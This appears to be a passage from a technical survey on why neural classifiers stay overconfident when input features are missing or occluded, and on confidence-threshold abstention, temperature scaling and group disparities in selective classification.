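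The theorem covers linear classifiers with two or more labels, and deep networks only in restricted cases, such as when training changes a single layer and the hidden units eventually stop switching on and off. It also requires separable data. If 80% of identical inputs carry label A, the data is not separable, and the best logit for them is only 1.39. But a model with more parameters than examples can often separate even data with noisy labels. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, proved that running gradient descent to convergence on such data leaves a calibration error that does not go away. If training stops at the right time, the probabilities approach the true ones as the data grows. The stopping time in the proof depends on the true parameters, which are unknown in practice.

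Early stopping would also help the two-feature classifier. At a full-evidence logit of 4, its confidence is 98.2% with both features and 88% with only one. A threshold of 90% would separate the two cases, although 88% is still far above 70%.

The account fits the findings on deep networks in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). Once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, training can reduce the loss further by raising the network's confidence. Late in one training run on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss rose. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving calibration well past the amount that was best for accuracy.

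*Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) prevents logit growth by holding the length of the logit vector constant during training. In its example, a conventionally trained network gave a confidence of 1.0 to both a familiar and an unfamiliar image. After training with normalised logits, the confidence was 0.66 for the familiar image and 0.14 for the unfamiliar one. This is one illustrative pair, but it suggests that large logits can hide a difference the network is able to represent.

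### Combinations that never occur in training

Large logits explain why confidence can be high on half the evidence, but not which label the classifier favours. In the first coding, the logit for a complete input depends only on the sum of the two weights. The pairs 6 and 6, 12 and 0, and 20 and −8 all give a logit of 12 and the same training loss. When an A has only feature 2, the first classifier predicts A with 99.75% confidence, the second is tied at 50%, and the third predicts B with 99.97% confidence.

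Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount on every complete example, so the difference between them depends on their starting values and not on the training data. If both weights start at zero, both end at 6, while unequal starting weights lead to a different split.

Adding incomplete examples to the training data would determine both weights. If feature 2 sometimes appeared alone and was right 70% of the time, those examples would move its weight towards 0.85, the logit of 70%, and the weight on feature 1 would increase to fit the complete inputs.

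Li and Hoiem argue more generally, in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, that the loss leaves predictions "unregulated and unstable" wherever the training data has almost no inputs. They trained a network to tell men from women on faces aged 18 to 59 and tested it on younger and older people. Its error rate was 2.8% on familiar ages and 14.7% on unfamiliar ones. Among answers with at least 99% confidence, errors were 12 times as common for the unfamiliar ages. The photographs were complete, so this experiment on unfamiliar faces is only indirect evidence about missing features.

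### What softmax discards

So far B has had a fixed logit of 0. A network normally computes a separate logit for each label, and softmax then uses only the differences between them. Adding the same constant $a$ to every logit changes nothing:

$$\frac{e^{z_k+a}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+a}} = \frac{e^a\,e^{z_k}}{e^a\sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_k$$

*Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (2024) uses this identity to prove that a longer logit vector need not mean a different confidence.

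The lost constant can be the evidence that an animal is present. Suppose that in the classifier of wolves and dogs, features common to both animals, such as fur and legs, add 8 to both logits, and snow adds 6 to the logit for "wolf". A wolf in the snow then gets logits of 14 for "wolf" and 8 for "dog", while an empty snowfield gets 6 and 0. The difference is 6 in both cases, as it was for the single-feature input above, so the classifier gives "wolf" 99.75% confidence whether or not there is an animal in the picture. The largest logit does differ, at 14 for the wolf and 6 for the empty snowfield, so some detectors of unfamiliar inputs use it.

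Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so it doesn't change the cross-entropy loss either. The loss therefore doesn't require a network to produce higher logits overall for pictures of animals than for empty fields, though it may end up doing so. *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers for Predictive Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2020) calls the requirement that the known classes share all the probability a closed-world assumption.

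### Scaling an input up and taking features away

ReLU units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. For networks built from these units, *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings softmax confidence arbitrarily close to 100%.

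Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiply an input $\mathbf{x}$ by a growing number $\alpha$. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the scaled input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of class $k$ is

$$z_k(\alpha\mathbf{x}) = \alpha\,\mathbf{v}_k\cdot\mathbf{x} + a_k$$

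The gap between the top class and any other grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the confidence approaches 100%. The proof's one condition is that no two classes have the same linear part $\mathbf{v}_k$ in a region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network.

In the first coding, an A with only feature 1 has a logit of 6. Doubling the strength of that feature brings the logit back to 12 and the confidence to 99.9994%, although feature 2 is still missing.

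Hein and colleagues also tested this on real networks by scaling up random noise images until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values above the valid maximum. The theorem assumes inputs without an upper limit, so it does not directly apply to images. Still, when the pixels were forced back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images kept a confidence above 95% in every ordinarily trained network. Radial basis function networks avoid this problem because their units respond only near the training points, so their confidence provably approaches an even split between the classes far from the data.

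The theorem has little bearing on missing features, because its proof scales the input up, whereas removing features often shrinks a network's activations. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce smaller activations in the later layers, since they align poorly with the directions the weights respond to. The output then depends mostly on the biases and moves towards a constant. For classifiers trained with cross-entropy, this constant is often close to the label frequencies in the training data. The pattern held across eight datasets of images and text, with exceptions such as adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause errors.

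This helps confidence thresholds work when labels are balanced and the drift is nearly complete. It fits the results in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021), where softmax confidence separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of 84% even on a dataset that was a poor fit for the method because many training inputs also had low confidence.

However, a partial drift may not lower confidence enough, since moving halfway from a logit of 12 to 0 still leaves it at 99.75%. Lopsided label frequencies can also keep confidence high. If 95% of the training x-rays show no collapsed lung, a network that falls back on the label frequencies predicts "no collapse" with 95% confidence and passes a threshold of 0.9. In the second coding, the bias alone gives B a confidence of 99.75% even if the two labels are equally common, because an input with no features looks like an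 ordinary B.

### What temperature scaling can and cannot change

If the logits are too large, temperature scaling can shrink them by dividing them all by one number $T$. Guo and colleagues chose the $T$ that gave the lowest cross-entropy on held-out data, which they assumed came from the same distribution as the inputs the classifier would receive in use. They measured the result by expected calibration error, which groups answers of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced this error from 16.5% to 1.3%.

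A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence on every input with unequal logits, whether or not features are missing. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising the temperature always increases a prediction's uncertainty, as measured by entropy. They also proved that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes the predicted label. An untreated patient whom the classifier labels "no collapse" therefore keeps that label at any temperature.

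If the classifier in the first coding is right on 98.2% of held-out inputs with both features, the best temperature is 3, because it reduces their logit from 12 to 4, which gives a confidence of 98.2%. An input with one feature then has a logit of 2 and a confidence of 88%. After this calibration, a threshold of 0.9 declines that input and still accepts the complete ones.

When only one feature is present, the confidence is still too high, because that feature is right only 70% of the time. No single temperature suits both these inputs and complete ones. Correcting the confidence on one feature would take a temperature of about 7.1, which would lower the confidence on complete inputs to 84.5%. The system would then decline inputs that it gets right 98.2% of the time.

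With two labels, changing the temperature has the same effect as moving the threshold. A threshold of 90% at a temperature of 3 accepts the same inputs as a threshold of 99.86% without scaling. With more labels, changing the temperature can alter how some inputs rank by confidence, but it still uses only the original logits. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), a study of degraded images, likewise attributes its negative result with temperature scaling to the method's limits, since it only redistributes probability and cannot create a missing signal.

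The choice of held-out data can make the problem worse. Mattei and Loureiro proved that if a classifier makes no errors on the held-out set, the best temperature is effectively zero, which pushes its confidence towards 100% even on incomplete inputs. A classifier may make no errors just because the set is too small. One precaution they describe is to forbid temperatures below 1.

A milder version of the same problem occurred with chest x-rays. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures for two networks and two conditions on one collection of images, where the networks were under-confident. The temperatures for collapsed lungs were 0.805 and 0.820. On x-rays from a second collection, these temperatures raised the confidence of wrong answers in all four cases. In the two-feature example, a temperature of 0.8 would raise the confidence on one feature from 99.75%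 to 99.94%.

Temperature scaling usually helps on unfamiliar inputs, but not enough. In the experiment with faces, Li and Hoiem found that it cut calibration error from 0.013 to 0.004 on familiar ages, but only from 0.109 to 0.087 on unfamiliar ones. A higher temperature would have suited the unfamiliar faces better. They also tried raising the temperature with each input's novelty, which could in principle treat incomplete inputs differently from complete ones. The fitted effect of novelty was usually zero, possibly because the held-out data contained too few novel inputs. When they tuned on a mixture that included unfamiliar faces, this method did better than a single temperature, with a loss of 0.297 against 0.328.

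Developers can broaden the calibration data without knowing what will go missing. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) compared calibration methods on eight tasks with realistic changes in the data, such as new scanners or different patient populations. For single networks, adding a few unrelated images, pictures of textures, to the calibration set helped most. Better calibration on the changed data often meant worse calibration on ordinary data, a similar trade-off to the choice between temperatures of 3 and 7.1 in the two-feature example.

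## Confidence measured when features are removed

The two-feature classifier stayed 99.75% confident after losing half of its evidence. Researchers test whether trained networks behave the same way by removing part of an input and recording the network's confidence on the rest. Two early studies, from 2018 and 2020, searched each input for the smallest part that still produced the same prediction, and people could make little sense of these parts. Later work removed content in more ordinary ways, such as hiding an object or dropping frames from a video, and its results vary more.

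### The smallest image that keeps a prediction

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, measured how few pixels a network needs. Suppose a network assigns image $x$ to class $c$ with probability $f_c(x)$. A sufficient input subset $S$ is a minimal set of pixels for which

$$f_c(x_S) \geq \tau$$

where $x_S$ shows only the pixels in $S$, and $\tau$ is a confidence threshold such as 0.99. Masking a pixel means replacing it with the average value over all images. The search works as follows:

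1. Take an image on which the network's confidence is at least $\tau$.
2. Mask each visible pixel on its own and record the confidence in $c$ without it.
3. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss lowers that confidence least.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no pixel is visible, keeping a list of the order.
5. Restore the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches $\tau$. The restored pixels form the subset.

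Because the search selects pixels one at a time, it can miss a smaller subset. It is also slow, taking about 525,000 runs of the network for a CIFAR-10 image of 1,024 pixels. A photograph from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, would take about 4 billion runs, so Carter and colleagues used gradients to mask 100 pixels at a time in those images.

Three common networks needed on average only 2.2% to 2.5% of a CIFAR-10 image, or about 25 pixels, to classify it with at least 0.99 confidence. A second test kept the last 5% of pixels left by the search in every test image, whatever the original confidence. Mean confidence in the predicted class was slightly higher on these subsets than on the full images, by 0.035, 0.016 and 0.012 for the three networks, and accuracy hardly changed. The search explains part of the rise, since masking a pixel that counts against a class raises confidence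 in that class.

Four people tried to label 100 of the images that the networks had classified with at least 99% confidence. They were right 19.2% of the time when they saw 5% of the pixels, 40.0% when they saw 30%, and 68.2% when they saw half. Guessing would give 10%, and people get about 94% right on whole images.

On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed an average of 9.1% of the image to reach 90% confidence. The remaining pixels were sometimes recognisable as shortcuts. They traced the plate and the table for a pizza, included bamboo for a giant panda, and were in the sky for a traffic light.

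The subsets were specific to one network. A ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18 with a different random start reached only 25.8% on them, and the other two architectures reached 29.2% and 27.5%. This fits the multi-view model, in which the evidence each network learns depends on chance. It could also mean that the search for subsets exploited quirks of a single network.

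Carter and colleagues argue that the subsets contain real statistical signals, because new networks trained only on such subsets reached 92.5% to 95.0% accuracy on the matching subsets of test images. But the first network picked the pixels to support its own prediction, so the new networks may have been able to infer that prediction, and hence the label, from the pixels' positions. Networks trained on a random 5% of pixels, whose positions contain no information about the label, reached 50% to 54%.

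Oversized logits account for some of the effect. After temperature scaling, VGG16, one of the three networks, gave at least 99% confidence to only 23 of the 10,000 test images, down from 9,048. The other two still gave that confidence to more than 5,800 images each, and needed only 2.9% and 3.5% of the pixels to do so.

### Questions reduced to a word or two

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, had already run a similar experiment on text. They defined the importance of a word $x_i$ as the confidence lost without it:

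$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

Here $f(y \mid x)$ is the confidence in the original prediction $y$, and $x_{-i}$ is the input without that word. Their procedure, input reduction, removes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the others and continues as long as the prediction stays the same. In practice they estimated importance from gradients. To find even shorter inputs, they used a beam search, which can remove any of the five least important words at each step.

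Input reduction requires only that the answer stay the same, whereas the pixel search sets a minimum confidence. The final confidence in input reduction is therefore a result of the experiment, although removing the least important words tends to keep it high.

Feng and colleagues tested three tasks:

- finding the answer to a question in a paragraph
- deciding whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither
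- answering questions about an image

In the tasks that paired a question with a paragraph or an image, only the question was shortened. In the task that paired two sentences, only the second was shortened. After reduction, questions about paragraphs averaged 2.3 words, second sentences 1.5 words, and questions about images 2.3 words. Confidence fell slightly on the paragraph and sentence-pair tasks and rose on the image task.

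In one example, a paragraph describes how the inventor Nikola Tesla spent money from an investor, Astor, on experiments in Colorado. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the model's confidence in the same correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Some reductions lowered confidence. On the sentence task, reducing one input to the word "dancing" lowered it from 0.977 to 0.706, so an abstention threshold of 0.9 would catch that case.

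In another example, a paragraph names the practice grounds of two football teams, and the question asks where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. The search removed "Broncos" first, which made the question unanswerable, but the model's confidence in the start and end of its answer barely changed, from 0.90 and 0.89 to 0.92 and 0.88. Confidence stayed at about that level as the search cut the question down to "Where did practice Super?" and fell to 0.40 and 0.50 only when "Where" was gone too.

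People did much worse on the reduced inputs. On the paragraph task, their score for overlap with the correct answer dropped from 80.6 to 31.7, and on image questions, their accuracy dropped from 76.1% to 40.6%. The exception was pairs of sentences with no clear relation, where accuracy fell only from 55.4% to 52.7%.

These reduced inputs did transfer between models, with a second network giving the same label to 81.3% of 150 reduced sentences from the sentence task. Feng and colleagues mention earlier evidence that the wording of the second sentence in this dataset often reveals the label. If both networks learned such cues, they would give the reduced sentences the same label, whereas the pixel subsets seem to depend on what one network happened to learn.

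Input reduction gave similar results on versions of the paragraph model saved early in training, so the growth of logits late in training can't fully explain the effect.

### What the searches leave open

The networks in these two studies are long out of date, and even for those networks the results need careful interpretation. There are more than $10^{86}$ ways to keep 51 of an image's 1,024 pixels, so a search guided by confidence can find a subset that produces a confident answer even if almost none do. The experiments therefore show that these networks can give confident answers on meaningless remnants of an image, but they don't measure how often a badly cropped hospital x-ray would produce one.

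The result was very different when Carter and colleagues removed pixels at random. With 5% of the pixels left, the accuracy of the same CIFAR-10 networks fell to 10%, which is chance. These figures are for accuracy, so they don't show whether an abstention threshold would catch the errors.

For text, Feng and colleagues showed people a searched remnant next to a random one of the same length. People preferred the searched one between 42% and 62% of the time, depending on the task, so the searched remnants seemed hardly more sensible to them than the random ones. However, fine-tuning the paragraph model to be uncertain on searched remnants raised the average length of its reduced questions from 2.3 to 5.0 words, while fine-tuning on random remnants did not help.

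A masked image is also unlike anything in ordinary training data. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and found that a standard network, ResNet-50, increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were masked first, so the mask was adding evidence as well as removing it.

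In Carter and colleagues' experiments, Inception v3 was right only 0.75% of the time when shown a random 10% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. After training on images masked this way, it was right 64.5% of the time, compared with 77.2% for the original network on whole images. The masked images still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network could not use it in that form.

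A vision transformer avoids part of the problem. It cuts an image into patches and processes them as a set, so an experimenter can leave patches out without filling the holes. Jain and colleagues found that a vision transformer usually kept its prediction when large parts of the image were missing, and otherwise tended to choose a related class.

The share of an image removed also does not measure the share of evidence removed. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026), masking more than half of the patches, mostly background, did not reduce a transformer's accuracy. Masking 70%, starting with patches that mostly showed the object, reduced it by up to 60%. A classifier may therefore be right to stay confident after half of an image is removed.

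### Hidden and missing objects

A more realistic test is to remove the object. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, erased the labelled object from 1,137 ImageNet photographs and filled the gap with plausible background. Six representative models still gave the missing object as their first answer 13.3% of the time on average, over a hundred times the rate of random guessing. Like the empty snowfield, these pictures show only the background that usually accompanies the object. Even if the object were only hidden, that background would justify an average confidence of about 13%, far too low to pass any useful threshold.

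Partial occlusion leaves some of the object visible, so high confidence can still be justified. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (2024) found that vision transformers were only modestly less accurate than people on partly covered objects. In *OASIC* (2026), textured coverings lowered accuracy far more than plain grey ones.

The most detailed recent measurements of confidence under occlusion concern object detectors, which search an image for a named object and score each match. He (2026), in *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation*, placed between 3 and 12 food items in front of a target, such as a soup can, in a robot simulator that counts the target's visible pixels exactly. The share of scenes with a visible target fell from 100% to 12%, but the mean score of one detector, Grounding DINO, stayed near 0.40 because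 it was matching other items of the same kind. The score was a reasonable indication that some such object was present, but a robot about to grasp the target needs information about that specific object.

Mean scores did fall for two other detectors, from 0.12 to 0.04 for OWLv2 and from 0.25 to 0.05 for SAM 3, but not enough to set a safe threshold. A threshold that kept 95% of the scenes with a visible target also let OWLv2 report the target in 95% of the most crowded scenes. Confidence can also fall when the target is still visible. With the items arranged in a ring that did not hide it, Grounding DINO's score passed its threshold in about 40% of scenes, down from all of them, so that threshold would have caused many false abstentions.

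On real video, He found that mean confidence fell from 0.73 to 0.53 when less than 30% of an object's usual area was visible. The detector still reported the object in 99% of those frames, and 94% of those reports gave the wrong location.

Other tasks show a similar pattern. *CAPTURe* (2025) tested Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text), on counting objects when some were hidden. The model tended to be less confident when its counts were further off, but it was still over-confident on some images. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) found that some strong models for mapping land from satellite data were over-confident in cloud-covered regions, although the paper's own model stayed close to calibrated.

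### Video with a third of the frames

In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google vision-language model that newer versions have since replaced. It answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first with up to 18 frames per video and then with 6. Its stated confidence fell only from 0.832 to 0.804. In a separate run, the average probability it gave to its chosen answer letter rose slightly, from 0.870 to 0.876.

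When two thirds of the frames were removed, accuracy fell only from 76.4% to 72.6%. Confidence fell by three points, which is close to what that drop in accuracy warrants. Ortiz concludes that confidence should have fallen much further with so many frames gone, but this overstates the problem because, as Ortiz acknowledges, neighbouring frames often show nearly the same thing.

A fixed threshold on stated confidence also worked better than the paper's conclusion suggests. With the threshold at 0.71, coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, while the error rate among the answers given stayed at about 9%. In the paper's main example of over-confidence, Gemini was right with a confidence of 1.00 when it had 18 frames and wrong with a confidence of 0.70 when it had 6, so this threshold would have stopped the wrong answer.

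Results were worse than the average suggests on questions about simple facts, such as who or what appears in a video. Coverage on these stayed at 81%, but errors among the 81 answers rose from 6 to 11. The sample is small, but this is the kind of failure a threshold is meant to prevent.

In a better test of missing evidence, all six frames came from one half of the video, so everything in the other half was absent. The table shows the results, with confidence measured from the answer letter.

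| Frames supplied | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| up to 18, whole video | 82.4% | 87.1% |
| 6, whole video | 81.3% | 87.6% |
| 6, first half only | 77.3% | 86.1% |
| 6, second half only | 78.7% | 87.2% |

With only the first half, accuracy fell by five points and confidence by one, so the gap between them nearly doubled, from 4.7 to 8.8 points. This result supports Ortiz's conclusion better than the evenly spaced frames do, although five points on 300 questions is only about 15 answers.

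Confidence can drop sharply when an image is badly degraded. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) set a confidence threshold at which a small vision-language model answered 90% of clean images. In very low light, the model answered only 48% at the same threshold, but its accuracy on the images it answered still fell from 98% to 88%.

The results also depend on how confidence is measured. For one small model in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers on clean images with an AUROC of 0.49, about chance, while internal confidence reached 0.92. In the video experiment, stated confidence was more responsive than internal confidence, so neither measure is always better.

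### A description in place of the image

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model from 2023, on 4,500 questions about photographs, first with the photograph and then with a detailed written description in its place. Accuracy fell from 88.3% to 72.3%, and expected calibration error rose from 0.088 to 0.254. Most of the calibration error with descriptions was over-confidence. If all of it was, the model's average confidence was about 98%, compared with 72% accuracy.

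Missing information explains only part of this. When Kim and colleagues fed the description to an image generator and gave LLaVA the resulting picture, accuracy recovered to 84.4% and calibration error fell to 0.149. The generator had only the description to work from, so the gain must come largely from supplying the information as an image. As with the black patches, the removal had also made the input unfamiliar.

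A second test removed pictures from 2,017 science questions without replacing them with descriptions. Accuracy fell from 54.5% to 48.6%, and calibration error rose from 0.305 to 0.377. If all of the calibration error is over-confidence, average confidence was about 85% with the pictures and 86% without them.

Kim and colleagues also trained a small module that produces substitute image features from the text. With the module and no pictures, calibration error on the science questions was only 0.094. Accuracy was 56.8%, higher than with the real pictures, so the module probably does more than fill in for a missing image. Its training on 2,000 text-only multiple-choice questions may have made LLaVA better at that format.

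The problem looks smaller in Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model than LLaVA. On exam questions that need no image, LLaVA's calibration error was 0.420, compared with 0.201 for its underlying language model. Qwen2.5-VL's error was 0.078, compared with 0.034 for its language model.

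## Abstaining when confidence falls below a threshold

The simplest way to abstain is to decline every input whose softmax confidence is below a set threshold. Chow's rule gives that threshold when confidence equals the true probability that the classifier is right. Confidence often doesn't equal that probability when features are missing, but a threshold can still help if the classifier is less confident when it is wrong.

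Suppose a classifier gets $C$ inputs right and $E$ wrong, and a threshold rejects a share $r_C$ of the right answers and a share $r_E$ of the wrong ones. Its accuracy on the inputs it still answers is

$$\frac{C(1-r_C)}{C(1-r_C)+E(1-r_E)}$$

Accuracy on the inputs the classifier still answers is higher than the original accuracy, $C/(C+E)$, exactly when $r_E > r_C$, meaning that the threshold removes a larger share of the errors than of the correct answers. For this to happen, errors must have lower confidence than correct answers often enough. That can be true across all inputs together and still fail for the inputs that lack a feature.

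In an example set of 1,000 inputs, 900 contain the feature that the classifier relies on most and 100 do not. The table shows how one threshold affects each group.

| Inputs | Right and wrong before | Right and wrong answers rejected | Right and wrong after | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| with the feature | 855 and 45 | 60 and 40 | 795 and 5 | 95% → 99.4% |
| without the feature | 60 and 40 | 40 and 8 | 20 and 32 | 60% → 38.5% |
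| all | 915 and 85 | 100 and 48 | 815 and 37 | 91.5% → 95.7% |

The threshold removes 89% of the errors and 7% of the right answers when the feature is present, but 20% of the errors and 67% of the right answers when it is absent. A classifier behaves like this if the feature's absence counts as strong evidence for the wrong label. Its errors then get high confidence scores, while its right answers rest on weaker evidence and get low ones.

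In the bottom row, accuracy rises by four points at 85% coverage. A developer who looks only at that row would miss that 32 of the 37 remaining errors are on inputs without the feature, which make up a tenth of the data.

Calibration doesn't prevent this. If the classifier gave all 852 accepted inputs a confidence of 95.7%, it would be calibrated on them as a whole, even though it is right on only 38.5% of those without the feature. If it gave all 1,000 inputs a confidence of 91.5%, it would also be calibrated, but a threshold could only accept all of them or none. A badly calibrated classifier can be much more useful if it is 99% confident whenever it is right and 98% confident whenever it is wrong, because a threshold of 98.5% then removes every error.

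### The distance from a perfect ordering

Rabanser and Papernot define the selective classification gap as the difference in accuracy between a perfect ordering and a real selective classifier at the same coverage. In the example, the coverage of 85.2% is below the original accuracy of 91.5%, so with a perfect ordering every accepted prediction would be correct, and the gap is 4.3 points. Calculated separately for each group, the gap is 0.6 points for inputs with the feature and 61.5 points for inputs without it.

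Their bound on the gap $\Delta$ at coverage $c$ has five terms:

$$\Delta(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{noise}} + \varepsilon_{\text{model}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{sample}} + \varepsilon_{\text{other}}$$

| Term | What it measures | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| noise | errors that even the best possible classifier would make on the accepted inputs | repeated or cleaner labels |
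| model | accuracy that the best possible classifier would add on those inputs | a larger or better pretrained model |
| rank | accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs | a score based on different information |
| sample | chance variation in a test set of $n$ inputs, proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ | more held-out data |
| other | imperfect optimisation and changes in the data after training | better training, adaptation to new data |

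For the ranking term, let $\eta(x)$ be the true probability that the classifier's answer to $x$ is right. Let $A^*$ be the share $c$ of inputs with the highest $\eta$, and $A$ the share $c$ with the highest confidence. Then

$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c) = \mathbb{E}[\eta(X) \mid X \in A^*] - \mathbb{E}[\eta(X) \mid X \in A]$$

If the labels in the worked example contain no noise, this term accounts for the whole gap.

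A missing feature can add to several terms. An x-ray that leaves out the decisive part of the lung adds to the noise term, because nobody could determine the label from that image. A classifier that ignores a visible collapse adds to the model term, and also to the ranking term if it is confident. If x-rays were cropped this way only after training, part of the loss comes from the change in the data.

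The bound needs one correction. Rabanser and Papernot describe the model term as the distance from the best possible classifier, but their formula gives zero for any classifier that always answers "yes". Suppose "yes" is right for 30% of inputs and nothing in an input shows which ones. At 20% coverage, the gap is 70 points, but their terms add up to 30. The definition in the table corrects this. The terms also overlap, since a better model usually ranks its answers better, so the bound is more useful as a checklist of causes than as a measure of how much each cause contributes.

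The experiments compared ordinary softmax confidence with temperature scaling and with ensembles that averaged the outputs of five networks. Temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged, while the ensembles narrowed it. The same happened when Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, answered multiple-choice questions.

Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three labels in which temperature scaling changes which of two inputs ranks higher by confidence. One input has the logits −2, −3 and −3, and the other has 0, −0.1 and −3. At a temperature of 1, the first has the higher confidence, at 0.576 compared with 0.512. At a temperature of 3, the second has the higher confidence, at 0.428 compared with 0.411. Such swaps are rare because they need a particular pattern among the lower logits.

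Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network to predict a classifier's errors from its internal features. On CIFAR-100 and a collection of car photographs, the small network's advantage over the classifier's own confidence in predicting errors grew as the classifier trained, with or without temperature scaling. This means a single classifier's features contained signs of error that its softmax confidence did not reflect. For ensembles, the advantage stayed near zero.

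Rabanser and Papernot also found a wider gap on distorted versions of a synthetic dataset, on CIFAR-10 images with noise, blur or simulated weather, and on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. They conclude that selective classifiers become confidently wrong when the data shifts in these ways. A wider gap alone is weak evidence for this, because the gap also grows with the number of errors. If a classifier ranks its answers at random, its gap at low coverage equals its error rate, so a drop in accuracy from 90% to 60% widens the gap from 10 to 40 points without any change in the ranking.

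### Accuracy in the worst group

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in trained networks as in the worked example. They took five datasets in which classifiers were known to use a shortcut, and divided each dataset by label and shortcut feature. The x-rays, for example, form four groups, based on whether there is fluid around the lung (the label) and whether there is a support device such as a chest drain (the shortcut).

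They trained a standard network on each dataset without group labels, then tracked each group's accuracy as they raised the confidence threshold. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. The table shows results for the group that had the lowest accuracy before any abstention.

| Task | Shortcut feature | Usual worst group | Its accuracy as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| blond or other hair | gender | blond men | falls |
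| water bird or land bird | background | water birds on land | rises and falls |
| fluid around the lung | support device | fluid but no device | rises and falls |
| toxic or harmless comment | mention of Christianity | toxic comments that mention it | rises and falls |
| relation between two sentences | negation words | neutral pairs with a negation | rises slowly |

On the sentence pairs, lowering coverage to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group. The difference between the two groups therefore grew from 12 to 20 points.

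Only the x-ray group lacks the shortcut. The other four have a feature that points to the wrong label, such as a land background behind a water bird. Jones and colleagues also strengthened the shortcut in the x-rays by choosing training images so that device and fluid were either both present or both absent in 90% of them. The link may be weaker in a hospital's own data.

We might expect a group that starts with lower accuracy to gain less from abstention. To account for this, Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a baseline that keeps the same number of right and wrong answers but draws them at random, regardless of group. In the worked example, the threshold keeps 815 of 915 right answers and 37 of 85 wrong ones. Keeping those same shares in every group would leave about 53 right and 17 wrong answers on inputs without the feature, an accuracy of 75%. The actual accuracy on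 those inputs after applying the threshold is 38.5%. On the real datasets, the worst group also did worse than under the baseline.

Groups also differ in how often they get an answer. At the example's threshold, the classifier abstains on 48% of the inputs without the feature and 11% of the others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can widen disparities because uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups. Patients in those groups can then receive both fewer and worse answers.

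### Why confident answers can be wrong more often

Jones and colleagues explain these results with the distribution of margins. The margin of an answer is its confidence if the answer is right, and minus its confidence if it is wrong. They measure confidence on a scale that keeps the order of the softmax probabilities. With two labels and a top probability $p$, it is

$$\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

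which is 0 at 50%, 1 at 88% and 2 at 98%. A threshold $\tau$ then rejects every margin between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. If $F(m)$ is the share of margins below $m$, the accuracy on the remaining answers is

$$A(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}$$

The theorem covers margin distributions that are symmetric around their mean and left-log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of the cumulative distribution function $F$ is concave up to the mean. As the threshold rises, accuracy never falls if the classifier starts with at least 50% accuracy, and never rises if it starts below 50%.

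Left-log-concavity requires that each time a cut-off moves one unit further below the mean, it removes at least as large a share of the remaining lower tail as the previous unit did. The normal distribution meets this condition. Moving the cut-off from one to two standard deviations below the mean removes 86% of the remaining tail, and moving it from two to three removes 94%. Some distributions with two peaks also qualify, but distributions with very heavy tails do not.

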